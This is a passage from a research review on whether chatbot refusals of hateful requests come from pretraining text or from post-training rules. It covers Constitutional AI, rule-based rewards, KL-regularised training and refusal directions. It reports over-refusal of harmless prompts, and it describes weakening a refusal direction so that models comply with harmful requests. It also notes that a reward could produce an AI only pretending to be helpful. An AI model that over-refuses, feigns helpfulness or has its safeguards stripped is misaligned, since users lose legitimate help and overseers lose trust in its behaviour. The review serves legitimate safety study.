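Later methods scored rule-breaking separately. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, including bans on stereotypes and hateful comments about a person's identity. Participants tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time. The researchers used their judgements to train a separate model to estimate how likely a reply was to break a given rule, and a high estimate lowered Sparrow's reward. After training, participants who tried to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for a simpler version. But Sparrow still showed biases between social groups across many answers, which a rule about single replies can easily miss.

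Anthropic replaced most of the human judgements about harm with AI judgements. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would often answer harmful requests. The method has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, then receives a written principle and an instruction to criticise its answer in that light, for example by identifying anything racist or sexist. It rewrites the answer, sometimes several times, and a pretrained model trains on the rewritten versions.
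2. The resulting model writes two replies to each request. Another model reads them with a principle and picks the better one. These choices train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning.

People wrote the principles, but they no longer had to label each reply for harmfulness. With too much training, the model became harsh towards users or added stock reassurances to most of its replies.

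The rules in Constitutional AI also depend largely on pretraining text for their meaning. A company may choose a principle that prohibits racist replies without defining racism, so the model that applies it must already be able to recognise racism. It can do so mainly because it was pretrained on a great deal of human writing about the subject.

OpenAI went further in breaking rules into parts. For GPT-4, the company had another model sort replies into classes, such as a refusal in the desired style, a rambling or evasive refusal, and prohibited content, and rewarded the chat model accordingly. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) developed this into the method of *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They split a policy into short statements about a reply that are either true or false, such as "the reply declines" or "the reply is judgemental". A language model estimates how likely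 each statement is to be true. The total score is then

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

where R_help comes from a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, each φ is the estimate for one statement, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much the statement counts.

Suppose a user asks for the speech praising Hitler, and the model writes four different replies. The numbers below are invented, and the estimates are rounded to 0 or 1.

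| Reply | Helpfulness score | Declines (weight +2) | Judgemental towards the user (weight −1) | Contains hateful content (weight −4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **2.5** |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1.3** |
| Disclaimer, then the speech | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **−2.0** |
| The speech | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **−1.5** |

The speech would score highest on helpfulness alone, but the brief refusal scores highest once the rule's three terms are added. Reinforcement learning typically compares each reply's score with the average, here 0.075, and makes the replies above it more likely. At first this favours both refusals. As the speeches become rare, the average rises, and once it passes the lecture's score of 1.3, training starts to make the lecture less likely too. After many rounds, the model usually gives the brief refusal.

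These terms apply only to requests the policy covers. For a harmless question about Hitler's speeches, a different set of weights would reward an answer and penalise a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, which covered hate speech, erotica, criminal advice and self-harm, the method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with answering harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

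Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model sometimes produces. If the four samples had all been speeches, the scores could not have favoured a refusal. Developers can avoid this problem by first training the model on example refusals. It also helps if the base model already refused occasionally.

### Reasoning about a policy before answering

In all these methods, the model can finish training without ever being shown the policy. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that OpenAI used for models that reason before they answer. The researchers gave a model a request and the relevant part of the safety policy, and had it reason about how the policy applied. Another model with access to the policy removed poor examples. The researchers then deleted the policy from the remaining transcripts and trained on the request, the reasoning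 and the answer, so the model had to learn to recall the policy. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a judge that had access to the policy.

Given the request for the speech, a model trained this way might generate hidden reasoning that the policy prohibits praise of violent extremism but allows analysis of Nazi rhetoric, then offer an analysis instead. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to following a rule in the everyday sense. OpenAI found that it made models harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

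A model that cites a policy in its reasoning might have refused anyway and cited the policy out of habit, so the citation doesn't prove that the policy caused the refusal. The researchers tried to limit one source of misleading reasoning by hiding the model's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning, so that the model earned no reward for making it look good. A direct test would be to train the same model on a policy without the section on hatred.

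### What the rules on hatred say now

Developers around the world have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*). OpenAI's Model Spec is among the most detailed. The October 2025 version added worked examples to its prohibition of hateful content (OpenAI, 2025). If a user wants an advertisement for a flatmate that says "no white people", the model should write the advertisement but leave out that condition. If the condition is "no parents", the model should include it. If a user asks for taunts to use against a gay schoolmate, the model should decline and offer jokes that put nobody down. If a user asks for a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, the model should write it, and refusing would break the Spec.

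Many readers could guess some of these answers without the document. The flatmate examples are harder, because advertisements contain both kinds of condition. A model that reliably drops one kind and keeps the other has probably learned the difference from a policy.

One of the five values in the October 2026 revision is minimising harm. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. Mowshowitz found that the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged and that the Spec is still the only source of top-level rules, which nobody else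 can override. The 2025 prohibitions of hateful content and extremist praise were at that level, so they have probably survived in substance. The new version also lets users ask for a one-sided argument. That should cover an essay arguing for lower taxes, but a top-level prohibition would still exclude the speech praising Hitler.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which includes help with biological weapons and the creation of child sexual abuse material but not racist or Nazi content. For such content, Claude is supposed to weigh possible harm and values such as equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups against others such as creative freedom and access to information. A novelist who needs a speech for a Nazi character could therefore get a different answer from someone who wants Nazi leaflets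 to hand out. Anthropic's usage policy does prohibit hateful content outright, but it sets terms for customers.

### When rules give way to values

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of separate principles, including one for choosing the least racist and sexist reply and others from Sparrow's rules and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 constitution is mostly explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and stresses that it sets out Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic worries that a model may learn something broader from narrow rules. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, could come to act like someone who cares more about avoiding blame than about helping. Marks and colleagues have a similar view of how training examples shape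 a model's persona.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though not as far. An earlier version of its Spec was meant to cover every reason for its models to refuse, according to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*. With the 2026 revision, OpenAI wants models to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is also exploring new training methods to teach these values, as Newsroom America reports, and admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz still describes the five values as rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the gap between the two has widened.

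Some evidence suggests that one very general principle can take the place of a list of specific ones. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models with AI feedback based on roughly one principle, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants, but more detailed principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

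That principle does not mention race or Nazism. A model that declines the Hitler speech after such training has connected "best for humanity" with "no praise of Hitler" without being told to, and it could only have learned the connection from text. Whether the rules account is true therefore depends on what "explicit rules" means. If a rule must be a sentence about hatred, the account could be false of a model trained only on general values, even if that model refuses every time. If a rule can be any standard that the developer adds after pretraining, the account is more likely to be true, but it explains less, because most of the content comes from human writing once the developer has supplied the aim.

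The published documents don't show which meaning fits a commercial chatbot. A company may publish broad values and still train a chatbot on thousands of examples of refusing racist requests, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI releases its full training data.

### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

A defender of the text account can point out that refusal takes little training. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens, while a few hundred example refusals can make a base model decline most harmful requests. Such a small set can hardly teach a model what hatred, fraud and violence are, so the model must have learned this during pretraining.

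An and colleagues tested a version of this argument with a method called response tuning. Ordinary training on examples uses requests paired with answers, but response tuning removes the requests and trains the model only on the answers. The researchers mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals, also without their requests, into sets of 1,000 ordinary answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that four models refused when the ordinary answers came from Alpaca, averaged over four tests of harm in general.

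| Base model | Answers only, no added refusals | Answers only, 500 refusals | Requests and answers, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

Gemma 2 9B learned almost as much from refusals alone as from refusals paired with requests. With only the refusals to learn from, it refused 88% of harmful requests and 32% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Its ability to tell the two apart must have come largely from pretraining.

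For the other three models, the pairs made a large difference. An and colleagues note that the difference was smaller for the larger of the two Gemma models, but size can't fully explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B is nearly as large as Gemma 2 9B and the pairs still made a difference of 29 percentage points. The choice of ordinary answers also mattered. With answers from LIMA, a small hand-picked collection, Llama declined more harmful requests after training on answers alone (85%) than after training on pairs (77%), but it also declined more than twice as many harmless ones.

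The refusals in this experiment, taken from the dataset in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024), also explained what was wrong with the request instead of just saying "I can't help with that". A model trained on 500 statements about why it won't assist with crime or violence has been given a policy, even if it has never been shown a criminal request. The experiment therefore separates learning to decline such requests from learning to recognise them, which post-training usually teaches together. The model needed the added text to learn that its speaker declines them, but it needed less help, or in one case hardly any, to recognise them.

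An and colleagues also tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B without further training. They gave the models a prompt with four sample answers, one of them a refusal, but no sample requests. The models handled both ordinary and unsafe requests about as well as they did when the prompt included the sample requests. The prompt also said that replies must not be racist, sexist or toxic and that the assistant could reject controversial topics. Like Ai2's result with system prompts, this result fits either account.

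*Refuse without Refusal* reports that the wording of example refusals matters a great deal, though it should hardly matter if post-training only switched on an existing ability. The researchers trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the form of the safety replies. Some gave a stock refusal followed by a reason, and others gave only the reason. Both forms taught Llama 3.1 8B to withhold help from nearly all plainly harmful requests. In one test it complied with 2% of them after training on either form, and in another with 2% or 6%, depending on the form.

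The difference appeared on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words in them. Llama answered only 39% of these questions after training on the stock phrase and the reasons, 71% after training on the reasons alone, and 80% after training on a version in which each reason named the specific act the user had asked about. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, at 49%, 75% and 83%. The stock phrase seems to have taught the models to react to words like "blow up" even when the question was about a balloon.

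Pretraining was identical in every version, so it cannot explain why one model answered twice as many harmless questions as another. It can explain why 256 examples were enough to stop most harmful replies, but the exact boundary between answering and refusing depended on how the developer had phrased those examples. Only some of XSTest's harmless questions concern discrimination, for instance against an imaginary group, and most of the rest just sound violent or criminal. The phrasing of training examples might matter less for hateful requests, because a slur or the name of a Nazi leader is often a better clue to what the user wants than "blow up" is. It might also matter more, because historians and moderators use the same words.

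## How the two influences combine

Before post-training, a model already gives some probability to refusing a request, and post-training changes that probability. For one common kind of post-training, a formula gives the exact result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the formula works like Bayes' rule, with the original model's probabilities as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

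### Reward with a penalty for change

Take one fixed request, such as the one for a speech praising Hitler, and let *y* be a possible reply. The prior π₀(y) is the probability that the model gives to this reply before training, and π(y) is the probability that it gives during training. The reward for the reply is r(y). Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible replies and log is the natural logarithm. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, written D(π‖π₀), which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the original model.

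Without the penalty, the best possible model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and list studies in which training on reward alone made models less fluent and more repetitive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately.

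The model that maximises J is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here exp(r(y)/β) is the number *e* raised to the power r(y)/β, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums in J merge into one:

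J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product under the fraction line equals Z π*(y), so

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. For any other model, J is lower than this maximum by β times the model's divergence from π*.

Korbak and colleagues also describe a case in which the formula is Bayes' rule. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive, then π* is the distribution of the original model's replies, given that the reply is inoffensive. A developer can also impose an absolute ban, which cuts the probability of forbidden replies to zero and leaves the others in their old proportions, so the prior still determines what the user gets instead. Suppose a base model refuses 48% of the time, writes the speech 40% of the time and rambles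 the other 12%. After a ban on speeches, it refuses 80% of the time and rambles the other 20%.

### The push in log-odds

Now suppose that every reply either refuses or complies, that all refusals earn the reward r_refuse, and that all compliant replies earn r_comply. Let p₀ be the probability of refusal before training and p* the probability at the optimum. Dividing the formula for refusals by the formula for compliant replies removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

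log[p* / (1 − p*)] = log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + (r_refuse − r_comply) / β

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of refusal, so the equation adds a reward term to the log-odds of the prior. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues prove the same equation for any two individual replies in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the KL penalty splits into one part for the balance between groups and further parts for the mixture within each, so the equation also holds for the two groups. If some refusals receive higher rewards than others, a weighted average that favours the higher rewards replaces r_refuse.

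The average refusal rates in *base llms refuse too* can illustrate the size of the push if we treat them as probabilities for a single request. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests, which gives odds of 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 and log-odds of −0.08. The chat models refused 90%, which gives odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.20. The push is the difference in log-odds, 2.28, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 9.75. If β were 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.228 would produce this push.

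The table applies this push to three starting points from the same post and its comments.

| Starting point | Refusal before the push | Odds before | Odds after | Refusal after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, average of three base models | 48% | 0.92 | 9.00 | 90% |
| Harmful requests, Pythia 12B | 13% | 0.15 | 1.46 | 59% |
| Harmless requests, average of three base models | 3% | 0.03 | 0.30 | 23% |

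The last row does not match what happened, because the chat models still refused only 3% of harmless requests. The push must therefore depend on the request, and for harmless ones it was close to zero overall. Developers aim for this with methods such as OpenAI's rule-based rewards. The base models already separated the two kinds of request by 3.40 in log-odds, and post-training widened the gap to 5.67.

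These numbers are only illustrations. The post reports the share of requests refused, based on one fixed answer to each, and this share can differ greatly from the probability of refusing any one request. That probability can also vary between requests. If a model refused half of the requests with a probability of 90% and the other half with 6%, its average would be 48%, but a push of 2.28 on every request would raise the average only to 69%. The real push may therefore have been larger. A better measurement would compare the probabilities that a base model and its chat version give to the same replies. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to recover the reward from this comparison, up to a constant that is the same for every reply to a given request.

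### How much the prior matters

A weak prior is fairly easy to overcome because the push required depends on the logarithm of the odds. A model that starts at 13% needs a push of 4.10 to reach 90%, and one that starts at 0.1% needs 9.10. The second prior is 130 times smaller, but the push is only a little more than twice as large. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a β of 0.001 is common, and that a reward difference of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the better reply over the other by more than 10⁴³. That is a push of 100, while a model with a prior of one in a million would need a push of only about 16 to reach 90%.

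With a penalty that weak, the post-training rules almost entirely determine whether a fully trained chatbot refuses, since almost any prior would lead to the same behaviour. If a developer rewarded praise of Hitler just as strongly, the model would produce it even if its training text overwhelmingly condemned him. However, no finite reward can make a model give a reply whose prior probability is exactly zero, and in practice even a one-in-a-million reply may be too rare to come up in training.

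The prior has a more lasting effect on wording. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two replies earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model, however small β is. If a base model is 15 times as likely to write "I can't help with that" as "I won't write that", and both earn the same reward, the ideal chat model will keep that ratio. Vicuna's refusals are long and moralising, while those of its base model, LLaMA 1, are blunt, so Vicuna's post-training must have favoured a style of refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

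When the rewards differ, β determines which reply is more probable. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a rarer reply a reward of 1.0 and a more common one 0.75. The formula predicted that the rarer reply would become more probable than the other once β fell below about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how post-training had changed the token scores of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then added that change to the scores of larger Llama 2 base models, which had no post-training of their own. They tested the models on ToxiGen, which gives a model a list of hateful statements about a group and checks whether it adds another. The 13-billion and 70-billion base models wrote toxic text 70% and 67% of the time. With the change added, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. In one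 example, the 13-billion base model added an insult to a list about disabled people, while the adjusted version wrote that it could not agree with or promote such beliefs.

This is good evidence that a push learned on one prior can work when added to another. It is weaker evidence for the exact equation, because the method adds scores one token at a time, the models come from the same family, and a push that was just strong enough would give the same toxicity rate of zero as one that was far too strong. The test also measured how the models continued abusive text, not how they replied to requests for it.

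### Dividing the credit

There are at least two correct ways to calculate what percentage of a refusal comes from human text and what percentage from the developer, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. In the example, the base models refused 48% of the time and the chat models 90%, so the first method credits the text with 48 of the 90 points, or 53%. The second method starts with a neutral model that refuses half the time. The developer's push alone would raise that model's refusal rate to 90.7%, and replacing its neutral prior with the real one would lower the rate to 90%. By this count, the text reduced the refusal rate by 0.7 percentage points.

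The two factors multiply to give the odds, so the effect of each on the probability depends on the other. The push of 2.28 in log-odds adds 42 percentage points to a prior of 48%, 46 points to one of 13%, and less than one point to one of 99%.

The push is also a net figure, because post-training rewards obedience as well as refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that obedience training contributed −1.50 and the rules about harm +3.78, for a net push of +2.28. With the obedience training but not the rules, the model would refuse 17% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model.

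The reward and the prior both depend on the pretraining text. Developers often build the reward model from the same language model they are training, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, so it detects a racist reply largely because of what it learned from human text. Changing the pretraining data could therefore alter both.

Questions about a specific change have answers, such as how often a given model would refuse without the rules, or with the same rules and different training text. The strict rules account predicts that a model would almost never refuse without the rules, and that adding them would greatly increase refusals. The strict text account predicts that the model would already refuse often, and that the rules would change little. The averages for harmful requests fit neither account, though the refusal rate without the rules and the effect of adding them could both be quite different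 for requests like the Hitler speech.

### Where the formula stops applying

Real training only approaches the optimum, and sometimes moves away from it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Its refusal rate on a test of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, a change of −1.76 in log-odds, when the training was meant to raise it. The training method widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies, but it can do so while lowering both, which makes other replies more likely. This tends to happen when the two replies are similar. In a simpler experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. Removing the most similar pairs from the data largely prevented the fall in refusals.

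A very small β causes a different problem. The network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then tends to settle on a few high-scoring replies. The model would still refuse, but with less variety than the formula predicts, so the prior would have less influence on the wording too.

Many chatbots are also trained with methods the formula doesn't cover. Training on example replies includes no penalty for diverging from the base model, and with enough repetition the model will copy the examples whatever its prior was. This stage usually comes before reinforcement learning, so the π₀ in the formula is normally a model already trained on example refusals rather than the base model itself. The formula also assumes a penalty on the reverse KL divergence, D(π‖π₀). GX-Chen and colleagues add that a penalty on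 the forward KL divergence, D(π₀‖π), has a different optimum, and that some algorithms meant to use the reverse may have estimated the forward by accident.

Some developers use no explicit penalty and instead stop training early. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues regard this as an implicit penalty in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They doubt that the exact Bayesian result still holds, but they cite experiments in which an explicit penalty gained no more true reward than early stopping. They conclude that the difference may matter little in practice.

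A larger gap concerns requests that never came up in training. The formula takes one request at a time and needs a reward for every possible reply, whereas a developer scores replies to a limited set of requests and relies on the network to generalize to other requests. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness could produce a model that predicts the words of a very helpful AI or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would score well. Similarly, a model rewarded for declining to praise Hitler might learn to decline praise of any Nazi, to avoid every question that names Hitler, or to write as a decent person would. All three earn full reward on the training requests, but they lead to different answers when a historian asks why Hitler's speeches moved crowds.

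## Where refusal is represented inside the network

Researchers who have a model's files can study how it arrives at a refusal, which the refusal itself does not show. They can record the numbers the model computes while it reads a request, such as the one for the Hitler speech, and change some of them to see whether the reply changes. By comparing a base model with its chat version in this way, they can find out which parts of refusal existed before post-training. Most of these experiments use harmful requests in general, and only two of the ones described here test hateful requests separately.

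### Measuring a direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. The medium-sized version of GPT-2 has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. A single number seldom has an obvious meaning, so researchers look for combinations that differ between one kind of text and another.

Most research on refusal does this with the difference in means. Researchers average the model's activations at one layer and one token over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, with these invented values just before the reply.

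| Request | Activations | Strength along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Speech praising Hitler | (6, 5) | 7.8 |
| Instructions for a bomb | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| Poem about autumn | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| Pasta recipe | (0, 3) | 1.8 |

The harmful requests average (5, 5) and the harmless ones average (1, 2), so the difference is (4, 3). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A request's strength along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second.

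The table shows only that strength correlates with harmfulness. To test whether strength affects the reply, researchers add the difference to the activations of a harmless request, which is called steering. For the pasta recipe request, this changes the activations from (0, 3) to (4, 6) and raises the strength to 6.8, within the range of the harmful requests. If the model then declines to give the recipe, the direction contributes to refusal.

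Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity of (4, 3) and (0, 1) is 0.6. When a model represents each token with thousands of numbers, two random directions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance.

The method picks up every difference between the two sets of requests. If the harmful ones happened to be longer, the direction would partly measure length.

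### A direction that causes refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a candidate direction for many combinations of layer and token, and kept the candidate that affected refusal most while disturbing other behaviour least. When they added this direction at a single layer, the models refused even harmless instructions. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous, and called a request for a list of verbs illegal and unethical. Weakening the direction made the models comply with harmful requests.

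Arditi and colleagues warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the pattern does, and that the pattern may represent something like "harm" or "danger". The reply about yoga fits that reading, because a model that represents yoga as dangerous would have a reason to decline. But the reply doesn't prove it, because a model that has already produced "I am unable to" will usually go on to give a reason, whatever caused it to start refusing.

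Arditi and colleagues also looked at four base models. Harmful instructions produced activations that closely resembled the refusal direction of the matching chat model, and harmless instructions did not. From this they concluded that safety training had repurposed an existing representation. They also wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but a later experiment showed that this was wrong for the three base models it tested. Different prompt formats may explain the disagreement. Arditi and colleagues gave the base models bare instructions, with nothing to indicate that an assistant would speak next, while the later experiment used a chat transcript.

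### Moving the direction between base and chat models

The later experiment also tested whether a base model and its chat version share a refusal direction. The researchers computed a direction from the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (whose chat version is Vicuna), and used both directions to steer the base model. Steering made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, weakening the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers inferred that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

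LLaMA 1 was an exception. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced incompetent refusals, and weakening that direction did not stop it from refusing. The base model's direction also did little to weaken refusal in Vicuna. Refusal in LLaMA 1 may therefore depend on more than one direction, and Vicuna's training may have changed the mechanism substantially.

LLaMA 1, the exception, was the control for ChatGPT's influence. Qwen and Gemma may share a mechanism with their chat versions only because they learned it from chatbot transcripts. But LLaMA 1 is also the weaker model, which could explain the exception instead, and results from one model are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

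Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, transferred refusal directions from base models to chat models. The table shows the share of 100 harmless requests that each chat model refused.

| Chat model | Without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |

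The base model's refusal direction had little effect on Llama and Gemma and a modest effect on Qwen. In the Llama family, the base and chat directions also had a very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. It has less effect on a second direction they computed, which separates true statements from false ones. The base model's version of that direction steered the chat models about as well as their own did.

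The low similarity in Llama may be partly due to the measurement, because the most effective direction came from a different token in each version of the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the transfer was also poor for Qwen and Gemma, where the layer and token were the same in both versions.

The base model's direction did work on a version of Llama 3.1 trained only on example answers. Steering with it made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that such training leaves a model easily pushed into refusing, and that the official chat model's preference training reduced this tendency. But that version was trained on a separate dataset and is not an earlier stage of the official model, so the difference between the two could have other causes.

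The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model is (1, 5). The chat model's direction still separates the base model's harmful and harmless requests by one unit. But the cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (1, 5) is only 0.20, so steering the chat model with (1, 5) mostly adds something unrelated to refusal. On this reading, the base model has the relevant pattern mixed in with much else, and post-training makes it more prominent and strengthens its effect on the reply.

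That would be evidence against the strict forms of both accounts. A direction from a chat model should have no effect in a base model if post-training built refusal from nothing, and the base model's own direction should work in the chat model if post-training added little.

### How the training method changes the computation

Du and colleagues compared finished models, whose developers had used different data and methods. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did the post-training themselves. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B each in three ways: on example answers, on example answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

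Each of the three training methods produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Training on reasoning gave the most distinctive result in all three models. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests grew gradually through the whole network after training on reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers after training with the other two methods.

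The methods also reduced harmful compliance by different amounts. On a test that included disguised harmful requests, Llama's harmful compliance rate was 65.5% before training, 34.3% after training on plain examples, 6.7% after training on examples with reasoning and 1.2% after preference training. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because preference training needs paired answers and so used a different set of prompts.

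The three versions of each model had identical pretraining, so pretraining cannot have determined the form that refusal takes. Nguyen and colleagues still think the concept of harm comes from pretraining, because changing the activations at the first layer affected refusal in all but one of the trained models. This is weak evidence, since their training could alter every layer, including the first.

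### One direction or several

The early experiments grouped all harmful requests together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

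Steering with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The hate-speech direction and the crime direction each made the Gemma and Llama 3 chat models refuse every prompt in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The style of the refusal varied. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while the group of directions that included hate speech produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

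Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why. These tools split a network's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. If refusals of hate speech use the same core as other refusals, findings about harmful requests in general probably apply at least partly to hateful ones.

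The steering results may overstate how similar the directions are. At the steering strengths used in the main comparison, the models refused almost everything, so any differences between the directions' effects would be hard to detect. All three models were chat models, so post-training could have produced the common core.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. One request in a set might ask for a nonexistent person's phone number and another for a real person's private number, and each had a counterpart that the model could properly answer. In six chat models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. They differed mainly in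 the later layers. Son and colleagues describe a process that first determines that the model will refuse and then specifies the grounds.

If "I don't know how" and "I won't" share much of their mechanism, an older base model that learned the first kind of refusal from forum posts already has part of what it needs for the second.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations was right about 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, in which the model refuses because it doesn't know the answer. One trained on knowledge refusals was right about only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would score 50%. Transfer was therefore weaker from knowledge refusals to safety refusals, which is the step the base model would have to make. Son and colleagues studied only chat models, three of which they had trained specifically to give both kinds of refusal.

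### Recognising harm and declining to help

A model could write the Hitler speech because it fails to detect that the request is harmful, or it could detect this and write the speech anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight chat models further on harmless material, such as general instructions, code and maths problems, to make 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

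They then used probes, which are simple classifiers that calculate a score from the activations. They fitted each probe to an original chat model, so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low, and applied it without any adjustment to the new versions. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat layout, just before the reply begins. To compare models, they calculated

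separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / typical spread of the scores

and divided the result for each new version by the result for its original. A value of 1 means that the probe works as well as before.

| Where the probe reads | 84 versions that refused less | 54 versions that mostly kept refusing |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the reply | 0.38 | 0.87 |

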